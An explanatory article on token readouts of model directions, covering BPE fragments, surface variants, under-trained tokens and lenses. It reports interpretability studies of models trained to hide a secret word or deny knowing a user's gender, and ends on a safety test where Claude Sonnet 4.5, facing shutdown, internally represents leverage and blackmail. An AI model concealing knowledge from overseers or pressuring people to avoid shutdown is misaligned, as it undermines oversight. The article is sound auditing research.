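# Subword fragments and under-trained tokens in token readouts of model directions

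## How a direction is read as a list of tokens

A large language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers without labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a neural network do, need a way to describe these vectors in words. One method that takes little computation uses the model's last matrix. The model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time, and this matrix turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher can multiply the same matrix by a vector from elsewhere in the model, sort the scores and read the highest-scoring tokens. If the list begins with "press", "news" and "media", the researcher has a first guess at what the vector is for.

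A token readout is a list of tokens computed from a vector, which is called a direction. Some directions are the output weights of a single neuron. Others are steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Many are dictionary features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a few active directions at a time.

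Token lists are hard to interpret because many vocabulary entries are not words. In most current models, a compression algorithm chose the entries by counting which symbols appear next to each other. The lists therefore contain pieces of words, several spellings of one word, and strings that rarely appeared in training. To judge a list, a reader has to know how its entries got into the vocabulary.

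### From text to scores

A language model takes in integers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer cuts the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbered 30,642 and 1,634. The number has no meaning of its own and only picks out a row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of trainable values per token. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that enters the model. In the largest GPT-2, it is 1,600 numbers long.

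*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a stack of layers around a residual stream, which is one vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

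After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Call the row of token *i* its output vector, *u*ᵢ. A token readout takes a direction *d* and gives every token the score

*s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · *d*

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Sort the scores, keep the *k* highest, and the readout is done. When a model predicts text it also converts the scores to probabilities, but that step preserves their order. Models normalize the vector before the unembedding too, which the formula leaves out, as Elhage and colleagues do in their own equations.

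The dot product equals the length of *u*ᵢ times the length of *d* times the cosine of the angle between them. The length of *d* multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the length of *u*ᵢ does. If *d* has length 1, a token whose output vector has length 2 and lies at 60 degrees to *d* scores 1.0. It ranks above a token whose vector has length 1 and lies at 30 degrees, which scores 0.87 despite being much closer to *d* in direction. The rule also returns *k* tokens for any vector, including one filled with random numbers, so a list of ten tokens is not by itself evidence that the direction means anything.

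Whether a token's output vector is the same as its embedding depends on the model. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix supplies both vectors, and Hugging Face's default GPT-2 configuration has tying switched on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists the design of about two dozen models. Gemma and Command R tie their embeddings, while Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 give each token two separate vectors. In untied models, the readout uses only the output vector.

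Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the embedding run backwards. They consider a model with no layers, where a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is score each token by how often it follows the current one, so "Barack" should put "Obama" near the top, not "Barack". Larger models keep this direct path alongside their layers. So in an untied model, a direction that resembles a word's input embedding may produce a list of the words that tend to follow that word.

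### The logit lens and what came of it

The readout became popular as a way to examine activations, the vectors a model computes while processing a particular text. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's final matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as though the model had stopped there. This method is called the logit lens because logits are the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

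The test passage came from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but from around the middle the top guesses were sensible, and later layers refined them. After "GPT-3, an" the guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175" the lens gave "million" and then a comma, where the text had "billion". After "aut", the beginning of "autoregressive", it first gave "oreceptor" and finally the correct "oregressive", both of which are tokens but not words.

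The same post warns that a list can miss information the model carries. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", cut off just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the token ranked low in the readout until the very last layers. GPT-2 evidently carried enough information to copy the word all along, in a form that the unembedding matrix did not decode.

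A model could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer and still do the same computation as GPT-2, but the lens would then give meaningless results at every layer except the last. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why trained models do not do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so leaving existing vectors as they are is easy to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

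These reasons suggest only a tendency, and some models depart from it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other families of open models. Even where the lens seemed to work, the way a feature was represented could change from layer to layer. The Jacobian lens, a more recent fix, uses an averaged linear approximation of the later layers to map the activation to the end of the model before decoding it into tokens.

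Researchers soon applied the formula to the model's fixed parts as well, since *d* need not come from a running text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), collects the main uses. A neuron's output weights give the tokens that the neuron promotes whenever it is active, and these often form a cluster such as "press", "news" and "media". The direction of a dictionary feature can be multiplied by the matrix in the same way. In one example, the top-scoring tokens are "Food" and "food", and the feature is interpreted as encoding food.

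Zhang and colleagues class the method as correlational, with low resource requirements. It needs no labelled data or extra training, but a high score does not show that the model uses the direction. The method also assumes that the direction is expressed in the same coordinates as the output vocabulary. Even if every direction aligned perfectly with those coordinates, problems with the vocabulary itself would remain.

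### How byte-pair encoding fills the vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where systems with a fixed list of whole words could not handle a word outside the list. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting symbols.

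*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, from Hugging Face, illustrates this with a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair "u" and "g" occurs 20 times across "hug", "pug" and "hugs", more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the eighth entry. The example works through the first three merges, and four more by the same rule turn every word into a single token.

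| Merge | Count | The five words afterwards | Entries that no longer occur on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + g | 20 | h ug, p ug, p u n, b u n, h ug s | g |
| u + n | 16 | h ug, p ug, p un, b un, h ug s | g, n, u |
| h + ug | 15 | hug, p ug, p un, b un, hug s | g, h, n, u |
| p + un | 12 | hug, p ug, pun, b un, hug s | g, h, n, u |
| p + ug | 5 | hug, pug, pun, b un, hug s | g, h, n, p, u, ug |
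| hug + s | 5 | hug, pug, pun, b un, hugs | g, h, n, p, s, u, ug |
| b + un | 4 | hug, pug, pun, bun, hugs | b, g, h, n, p, s, u, ug, un |

Only the last column matters for token readouts. BPE adds entries and never removes them. When "h" and "ug" merge into "hug", "ug" stays in the vocabulary, even after every word that used it has become a single token. At the end, the vocabulary has 14 entries, and the corpus uses five of them.

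Keeping the rest lets the tokenizer spell words that the corpus did not contain, such as "bug", which becomes "b" followed by "ug". But some leftovers have no such use. Sennrich and colleagues mention in a footnote that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", an intermediate step towards "safeguard", and that every occurrence in their training text had been merged into the longer word. They saw this as a curiosity because no such symbol appeared in their test data, and for translation they were right. But a model that gives every vocabulary entry an output vector would give "safeguar" a score in every readout, like any other token.

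Real vocabularies are built in the same way as the toy example, on a larger scale. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2's 50,257 entries are 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. Starting from bytes keeps the initial set small, because every character in every script can be written as one to four bytes, but it also means that a token can be part of a character. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 also use BPE. The main alternative, Unigram, works in the opposite direction, starting with a large set of candidates and removing those that contribute least. In Hugging Face's version of the five-word corpus, Unigram discards "pu" and "bu" early on, whereas BPE has no comparable step for removing tokens.

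### Spaces and capital letters

The five toy words had no space before them. In running text most words follow a space, and GPT-2's tokenizer attaches that space to the word after it, so the token " the" has four characters, including the leading space. Software prints this space as "Ġ" for GPT-2, as "▁" for models that use the SentencePiece library, and as an underscore in Land and Bartolo's lists. Some displays drop it, which makes different tokens such as " the" and "the" look alike.

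A second toy run by Hugging Face shows how quickly this multiplies the entries. The corpus is four short sentences about tokenization, and the run stops after 19 merges, at 50 entries. The entries include "is" and " is" as separate tokens. "Th" and "This" are there because three of the sentences begin with "This", and separate merges produced " th" and " the". BPE treats "T" and "t" as unrelated symbols, so a capitalized word gets its own token only if the capitalized form is frequent enough by itself. The run also produces " tok", " token" and " tokeni". In this corpus " tok" is always followed by "en", so after only a dozen merges " tok" is already an unused leftover like "safeguar".

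*bpe blues*, nostalgebraist's post criticizing GPT-2's tokenizer, looks up the ordinary English word "farther" in all four of its usual positions. The numbers in the table are the tokens' places in GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Form | Where it occurs | Tokens in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| " farther" | inside a sentence | " farther" (18485) |
| " Farther" | start of a sentence | " F" (376), "art" (433), "her" (372) |
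| "Farther" | start of a paragraph | "F" (37), "art" (433), "her" (372) |
| "farther" | lower case with no space before it | "f" (69), "art" (433), "her" (372) |

Of the four forms, only " farther", with a leading space and a lowercase f, is a single token. When GPT-2 is about to write the word in the middle of a sentence, the whole word can appear at the top of the list. At the start of a sentence, the best possible top entry is " F", which could begin thousands of words. One token later the list should have "art" on top, and a reader who does not know about the leading space will think of painting. The next token, "her", looks like a pronoun. The missing space is the clue that both are fragments, since inside a sentence the separate words would be " art" and " her".

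More frequent words instead have several entries each. "Example" has one entry with a leading space (17934) and one without (16281), and "hello" has at least two, " hello" (23748) and "Hello" (15496). Nostalgebraist describes this as several copies of English inside one vocabulary. The copies are incomplete, and each splits words differently.

### A partly accidental vocabulary

All of this depends on frequency, which depends on the text used to train the tokenizer. *Learning to Look Inside* (Pinter, Dredze and colleagues, 2021) tested how much by building a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from each of two random samples of one million sentences. The vocabularies differed in 8,620 tokens, or 27%, even though both samples came from the same copy of Wikipedia.

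The experiment was preliminary, described in only a few lines, and used Unigram, so there is no comparable figure for BPE. BPE has the same weakness in principle, because many pairs far down the list of merges have almost equal counts, and a small change in the text can reverse their order. Hugging Face notes that its teaching code and its production library produce different vocabularies from the same four sentences because they break exact ties differently.

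The vocabulary is fixed once the model's training begins, so a readout can list only tokens in that vocabulary. A word left out of it cannot appear on any direction's list, however closely the direction matches the idea. A word's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence until one has checked that the word is in the vocabulary.

### Three kinds of misleading entry

Most problems in reading a token list come from three kinds of entry. One kind is the fragment, a token that is part of a word or part of a character, such as GPT-2's "oreceptor". On a list by itself, "oreceptor" looks like noise. A reader needs to see the "aut" before it in the text to tell that the model was partway through a reasonable word, "autoreceptor".

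Surface variants are separate tokens for the same word that differ only in a detail such as a leading space or a capital letter. For example, "Food" and "food" are at the top of the list for the dictionary feature in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Readers may become overconfident that the feature represents a food concept if they treat the two entries as separate pieces of evidence, because they may be counting one word twice.

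Under-trained tokens are tokens that occurred rarely or never in the model's training text. This can happen because developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller collection of text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo found to be under-trained in GPT-J, a model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. Such a token still has an output vector, which training shapes mostly by lowering the token's score wherever another token is the right answer. The token can rank high on a list even if the model has learned nothing about what the string means.

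## One word under several entries: Llama 2's inner language and models trained to hide a word

Surface variants such as "Food" and "food" can inflate the evidence for a word, but they can also make the word look weaker than it is. When a researcher converts an activation's logit lens scores to probabilities, the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, and the word's probability is split among its spellings.

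Suppose "gold" has five vocabulary entries and the lens gives each 0.07. Another word, "brass", has one entry at 0.10.

| Rank | Entry | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | " brass" | 0.10 |
| 2 to 6 | " gold", "gold", " Gold", "Gold", "GOLD" | 0.07 each |

The five forms of "gold" have a combined probability of 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, three and a half times that of "brass", but anyone who reads only the top entry will report "brass". Because probability grows with the exponential of the score, "brass" ranks first with a score only ln(0.10/0.07), about 0.36, higher than that of each form of "gold". Adding up the five equal forms has the same effect as raising the score of one form by ln 5, about 1.61. The order of two words can therefore depend on how many ways of writing each one were frequent in the tokenizer's training text.

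### Llama 2 between French and Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had to deal with this because they measured the probabilities of whole words. They wanted to know whether a multilingual model uses English internally when the prompt contains none. They studied Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively and all have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

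The experiments use three tasks in which the next word is obvious. A translation prompt has five lines. The first four each pair a French word with its Chinese translation, both in quotation marks. The fifth gives "fleur" (flower) and stops just after the opening quotation mark for the Chinese word. The repetition task has the same layout but with the same Chinese word on both sides, so the model only has to copy it. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence, such as a description of something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

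Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to the last position of the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and repeated the experiments with 104 German, 115 Russian and 56 French words.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English version then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while that of the Chinese version grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family.

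In the 70-billion-parameter model, layers 1 to 40 gave a nearly uniform distribution, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with 15 for a perfectly uniform one. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy was 1 to 2 bits, equivalent to a choice between two to four equally likely tokens, and English was more probable than Chinese. Chinese became more probable in layers 71 to 80.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie nearer to English output vectors because the training text was so heavily English. They thought the evidence fit this better than the simpler reading, in which the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates back. They measured how closely the internal vectors align with the output vectors of tokens in general, compared with how closely those output vectors align with each other. This "token energy"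 stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that hardly affect the lens. On this account, "flower" tops the list because its output vector is the nearest to the concept, and an English token list is weak evidence that a model is working in English.

Using the logit lens rather than the tuned lens mattered for this question. The tuned lens trains an extra map for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it would have learned to turn the English in the middle layers into Chinese.

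### What a prefix rule counts

For the main Chinese experiment, Wendler and colleagues could in most cases read the two probabilities straight off two tokens. Other languages, and some awkward cases in Chinese and English, needed a rule for words with several entries or several possible tokenizations. Their rule is

P(language) = Σ P(*t*), summed over all *t* in Start(*w*)

where *w* is the correct word in that language and Start(*w*) is the set of tokens that could begin it. The set contains every entry in the vocabulary that is a prefix of the word, with and without a leading space. For "flower" this means entries such as "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word. For Chinese and Russian, they also counted tokens for the first byte of the word's encoding.

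Adding the probabilities of the forms with and without a space fixes the split in the "gold" example. The shorter prefixes cover words that have no single token, like " Farther" in GPT-2, because the probability of such a word is assigned to its first piece. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens.

Many words can share a prefix, so the rule can credit a word with probability that belongs to others. Suppose the lens gives 0.30 to " flow", 0.10 to " fl" and 0.05 to " flower". The rule credits "flower" with 0.45, although the model may be about to produce "flow" or "flight". Short prefixes are especially doubtful evidence for a word that has its own token. A tokenizer normally splits the same string the same way every time, so if " flower" is a token, the training text will almost always have represented the word with that token. Probability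 on " flow" then mostly belongs to other words. Bytes are even more ambiguous, since the first byte in the encoding of "花" (flower) also begins 4,095 other characters.

To avoid one version of this error, Wendler and colleagues dropped any word that shared a beginning token with its English translation, since a rule based on prefixes could not have distinguished the two languages. For example, they dropped the French "photographier" because "photo" also begins "photograph". Their filter cannot catch unrelated words with the same beginning.

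This weakness probably doesn't explain the main result. An English word usually has more prefixes in the vocabulary than a single Chinese character does, so the rule favours English. But in the early layers, where the distribution is nearly uniform, even eight prefixes would have a combined probability of only about 8/32,000, or 0.00025. In the middle layers, a handful of tokens hold most of the probability, and in the published example they spell "flower" in full. Most Russian words start with a fragment, so the rule is more likely to inflate the Russian figure, yet English still came first.

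Counting short prefixes is a bigger problem for a side finding. When Llama 2 copied Chinese words, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or ahead of it, unlike in the other main languages. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the detour through English is smaller where a language has whole-word tokens of its own. Their test of Estonian doesn't fit this well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers of the copying task, much as Chinese did. Either whole-word tokens are not the reason, or counting short prefixes inflated the probability of Estonian.

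### Twenty models with a secret word

Llama 2 was not trained to keep "flower" out of its output. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a word, to test whether a token readout would recover it.

They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play a game like Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret noun, such as "smile", "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations, and a check removed any that contained the secret word or a forbidden variation like "moons", so the copies had to work out the word from the hints. All 20 secrets were single tokens, the easiest case for a readout.

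While a model gave its hints, the secret word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. For "smile", the probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37. Such peaks often occurred at tokens that were easy to predict, like "a" and "the". To guess the word automatically, Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 32 to every position of the response, averaged each token's probability over the positions, removed the tokens that the model had written, and returned the tokens with the highest averages as guesses.

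Each model answered ten requests for a hint. For each method, the table gives the share of models for which it found the word at least once, the share for which its most frequent guess was right, and the share of all 200 responses for which its guess was right.

| Method | At least once in ten | Most frequent guess | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 20% | 35% |
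| Asking for the word directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |

The lens ranked the word first at least once for 7 of the 20 models and in the top five for 15. This is much better than asking the models for the word, but worse than giving the hints to another language model. Cywiński and colleagues expected the hint method to fail, though, on secrets that a model does not spend the whole conversation describing.

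The procedure ranks each token separately, without merging variants of the same word. If a secret word's probability is split between " smile", "smile" and " Smile", one of those tokens must rank first on its own. The top-five method is less strict, but its five tokens may include several variants of the same word. The rise from 35% to 75% could mean that the secret word often ranked just below a different word, or that its variants would have ranked first if their probabilities had been combined. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

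Removing the tokens that the model wrote raises a similar problem. If a response contains " color", the procedure removes that entry. But "Color" at the start of a sentence is a different entry, so it can remain a candidate even though the response contains the word.

### A hundred tokens and a reader

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained new Gemma 2 9B models to hide "gold", "moon" or "flag" and had a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, guess the word. This auditor received one prompt and one response. In the test condition it also received the top 100 tokens from a logit lens at layer 32, read at the markers that open the model's turn. The list kept all variants of a word as separate entries, leaving the auditor to merge them.

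On ordinary requests for hints, the auditor guessed the word in 42.1% of trials with the transcript alone and in 84.0% when it also had the tokens. When Cywiński and colleagues took the tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, the success rate fell to 19.4%, less than half the rate without tokens. The auditor was instructed to treat high-probability tokens as strong evidence, and it evidently did so even when they were irrelevant.

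A second set of prompts asked for the word directly, some of them written as if by a developer. With these prompts, the tokens raised the success rate only from 1.1% to 4.1%. According to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse such a request without using its knowledge of the word, so the lens had little to detect in most of these responses.

They printed one complete list, for the model that hides "gold". Its response to "Clue me in." described something that is both a metal and a color. These are the first ten tokens:

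gold, Sorry, sorry, Sorry, gold, Gold, sorry, Gold, GOLD, golden

Five of the ten tokens are forms of "gold", four are forms of "sorry", and the other is "golden". Some entries look identical because the display omits leading spaces. Someone who used the first five tokens as guesses would be guessing only two different words.

The pattern continues further down the list. The first 26 entries contain six forms of "gold", five of "sorry", three of "golden" and two of "I". Five of the other ten also refer to gold, in other languages: the Spanish "dorada", the Chinese "金", the Turkish "altın", the Dutch "gouden" and "zlat", the beginning of the word in several Slavic languages. A reader who merges only entries that differ in capitals or spaces will still count these as separate evidence, but merging translations as well reduces much of the list to two ideas, gold and an apology.

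Repetition did no harm here and may have helped, because the auditor had to produce one word and a list full of "gold" makes the choice easy. The 84.0% result shows that a reader can use an unmerged list when the list is long and the answer is a single word. The auditor also had the hints, so 84.0% is not an estimate of how often the top token alone would have been right.

Split probability could do more damage in another setting from the same study. Cywiński and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. A small auditor then tried to reconstruct the instruction from at most ten tokens per position, excluding any with a probability below 10%. In the opening example, that threshold would remove all five forms of "gold" but keep "brass", which has a probability of exactly 0.10. The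 logit-lens tokens lowered the auditor's score from 23.7 to 18.5 on ordinary prompts, though they raised it from 13.4 to 21.4 on direct prompts. Nobody has shown that the threshold caused the drop, and the lists had other faults. Still, a cutoff should come after the forms of a word have been merged and their probabilities added.

In a third setting, the models had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. Showing the auditor 200 logit-lens tokens raised its success rate from 51.8%, close to chance, to 68.2%, while written descriptions of dictionary features raised it to 85.4%. This result is an exception to Cywiński and colleagues' conclusion that tokens generally work better than descriptions. A secret word has a vocabulary entry that the readout can find, whereas gender shows up indirectly, through names, pronouns and family words. The token lists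 often contained words for both genders, a problem that merging spellings would not have solved.

All the hidden-word figures call for caution, because the secrets were single tokens and because training on a small set of conversations about one word can leave traces in a model's activations that ordinary learning would not. In an earlier draft of the later study, Cywiński and colleagues found that this narrow training made the internal methods look unrealistically good, and they corrected it by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. The May 2025 paper describes no such mixing, so its success rates may be too high.

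### Surface form competition

The same problem was already known from the ordinary outputs of language models. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied multiple-choice questions where researchers take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose the right option is "computer". A model may put some of its probability on "PC", which is equally correct but isn't listed. Because probabilities sum to one, this leaves less for "computer", and a wrong option with no popular synonym can end up with the highest probability.

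Holtzman and colleagues adjusted each option's score for how likely the option is in that kind of task before the model has seen the particular question, instead of trying to list all the synonyms. This removes the advantage of strings that are common anyway. In an invented example, the question raises option A's probability from 0.001 to 0.02 and option B's from 0.01 to 0.05. A gets the higher adjusted score because the question made it 20 times as likely and B only 5 times, even though B is still more probable.

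Later work left more doubt about whether the competition was what limited models' accuracy. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the probability of each answer's synonyms, excluding the answer itself, summed over all answers. It also shows that competition cannot change the result if the probability on all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the remaining 0.15 cannot put the second ahead, even if all of it belongs to the second option's synonyms.

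The paper's main finding, given in its title, is that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options does not always raise accuracy, even though it removes the room for synonyms to compete. So a model can lose probability to synonyms and still choose the same answer, or it can get the answer wrong for some other reason.

Token readouts are much less likely to meet the safety condition. In the opening example, the gap between " brass" and the best form of "gold" is 0.03, and 0.83 of the probability lies elsewhere. A readout also has no fixed list of options that an experimenter could steer the model towards, so all the variants are candidates every time.

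Wendler and colleagues also ran into competition between synonyms. On the Estonian cloze task, the smallest Llama 2 had a success rate of zero after its last layer, and they noted that counting synonyms might have raised it. Their prefix rule counts different spellings and tokenizations of one word, but not a different word that fits the gap.

### Adding, taking the best, or averaging

For an activation, the natural way to combine a word's variants is to add their probabilities. The model writes one token at a time, so " gold" and "Gold" are mutually exclusive, and the probability of either is the sum. This also works for probabilities averaged over positions, as in the first hidden-word study, because the order of averaging and adding doesn't matter. But the sum must include every variant, even those below the cutoff of a printed list.

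Adding the probabilities of a word's entries assumes that the lens gives meaningful probabilities at a layer where the model is not yet producing output. It also favors words with many entries. Under a uniform distribution, a word with six entries gets six times the probability of a word with one, even though the activation contains no information about either. A researcher can correct for this, much as Holtzman and colleagues did, by comparing each word's total with its total on unrelated text.

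A bare direction, such as a neuron's output weights or a steering vector, has scores but no natural probabilities. One could put the scores through the same exponential formula, but the answer would depend on the length of the vector, which is often arbitrary. If two tokens score 3.0 and 2.5, the formula makes the first 1.6 times as probable as the second. Make the direction ten times longer and the ratio becomes about 148, with the ranking unchanged. That leaves simpler rules, such as giving each word its best score or its average score. In this invented case they disagree:

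| Word | Scores of its entries | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| brass | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Taking the maximum treats one good match as enough. It keeps the order of the original list and deletes each word's later appearances, so it is easy to apply and check. But a single odd entry can distort a word's score, and a word with more entries has more chances of scoring high by luck.

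If we score a word by the mean over its entries, we assume that a direction about gold should promote every way of writing "gold". Because each score is a dot product, averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the output vectors and scoring the average. The mean can be too low for words with rare spellings. For example, if "GOLD" mostly occurred in headlines, its output vector may differ from the others and lower the average, even though the direction strongly promotes the common forms.

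None of these rules defines what counts as the same word. Ignoring spaces and capitals is easy to automate, but matching plurals, "golden" and translations requires a dictionary or a judgment. A word that has no single token also has no complete entry for the rules to merge.

### When the spelling is the content

All of these rules treat the difference between " Word" and "word" as noise, but sometimes the direction represents that difference. As a simplification, suppose the output vectors of a word's capitalized and lower-case forms are *w* + *c* and *w* − *c*, where *w* is what they share and *c* is the effect of the capital letter. Their scores against a direction *d* are *w*·*d* + *c*·*d* and *w*·*d* − *c*·*d*. Merging the two forms by averaging their scores gives *w*·*d*, which does not depend on *c*.

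Now suppose that *d* promotes capital letters, as a model needs to do at the start of a sentence. " The" might score 2.0 and " the" −1.8. Averaging the two scores gives "the" 0.1, so it drops off the list. Taking the maximum keeps "the" at 2.0, but if the merged list is all in lower case, the reader sees "the", "in" and "we" and concludes that *d* promotes function words.

Merging can also combine different words that look alike, such as "May" and "may" or "Polish" and "polish". A leading space can matter just as much, since it distinguishes GPT-2's " art" from the "art" inside "Farther". Wendler and colleagues' prompts end with an opening quotation mark, so the correct continuation has no leading space. Their sum counts the forms with and without the space, which suits a question about language but cannot show at which layer Llama 2 rules out a leading space.

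Merging translations would lose information about the hidden-word models. In the later study, Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with a phrase announcing the secret word. The model that hides "gold" rarely completed the phrase correctly and often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". When they also asked for the word in another language, the model revealed it far more often. They suspect that training had suppressed the English token but not its translations. If so, a readout that merged "gold" with its translations would hide the difference that explains why asking in another language works.

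A researcher who keeps the unmerged list can check for this. If only one word's forms have very different scores, a rare spelling is a likely cause. If the capitalized forms of many unrelated words score high and their lower-case forms score low, the direction is probably about capitalization, and those entries should stay separate.

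## Words with no token of their own: "blackmail" in the readouts of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The rules for merging surface variants need at least one vocabulary entry that spells the whole word. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no such entry for "blackmail". Its tokenizer splits the word into pieces, so even when an activation is closely related to blackmail, the word can appear in a token list only as a piece such as "black".

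Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their main claim is that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and reason with. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in humans. Multi-token words are a side issue for that claim, but Gurnee and colleagues published the failures, tested the lens on longer words and tried a repair.

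### One vector per token

Where the logit lens decodes a middle-layer activation as it stands, the J-lens first estimates what the later layers would do to it. Take a text, a layer and a token position *t*, and ask how a tiny change in the residual stream vector *h* there would change the vector *z* at the end of the model, at the same position and at every later one. For one text the answer is a table of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

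*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over texts, positions *t* and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Each layer has its own *J*. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were already enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests. The readout of an activation is then

readout(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J h*))

where *W*ᵤ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual normalization and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If *J* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

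The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from what it does in one text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In that sentence, an activation that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8", but across a thousand unrelated texts the same activation mostly pushes it towards "spider". The J-lens therefore lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports a similar test on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spider" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed it only after layer 26.

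Without the normalization, the score of token *i* is the dot product of its output vector and the mapped activation, *u*ᵢ · (*J h*). This equals (*J*ᵀ*u*ᵢ) · *h*, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with rows and columns exchanged. So the lens is equivalent to a set of directions *v*ᵢ = *J*ᵀ*u*ᵢ, one for each output vector. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 directions at every layer, and a word without an output vector has no direction, however accurately *J* is estimated.

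Nor can one simply take the derivative of the whole word's probability. Suppose that "blackmail" consists of "black" and "mail". Then

P("blackmail") = P("black") × P("mail", given "black")

and the second factor exists only in a run where the model has already written "black". Gurnee and colleagues give this as the obstacle: to compute the gradient, one would first have to sample the word's opening tokens.

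### "black", "ext" and "phot"

The blackmail transcript comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model reads the emails about the affair, before it has written anything, the J-lens lists include "leverage", "compromise", "scandal" and "black". Gurnee and colleagues print "black" as "black[mail]", adding the bracketed half themselves. At one position and layer they examine more closely, the top entries are "black" and "ext".

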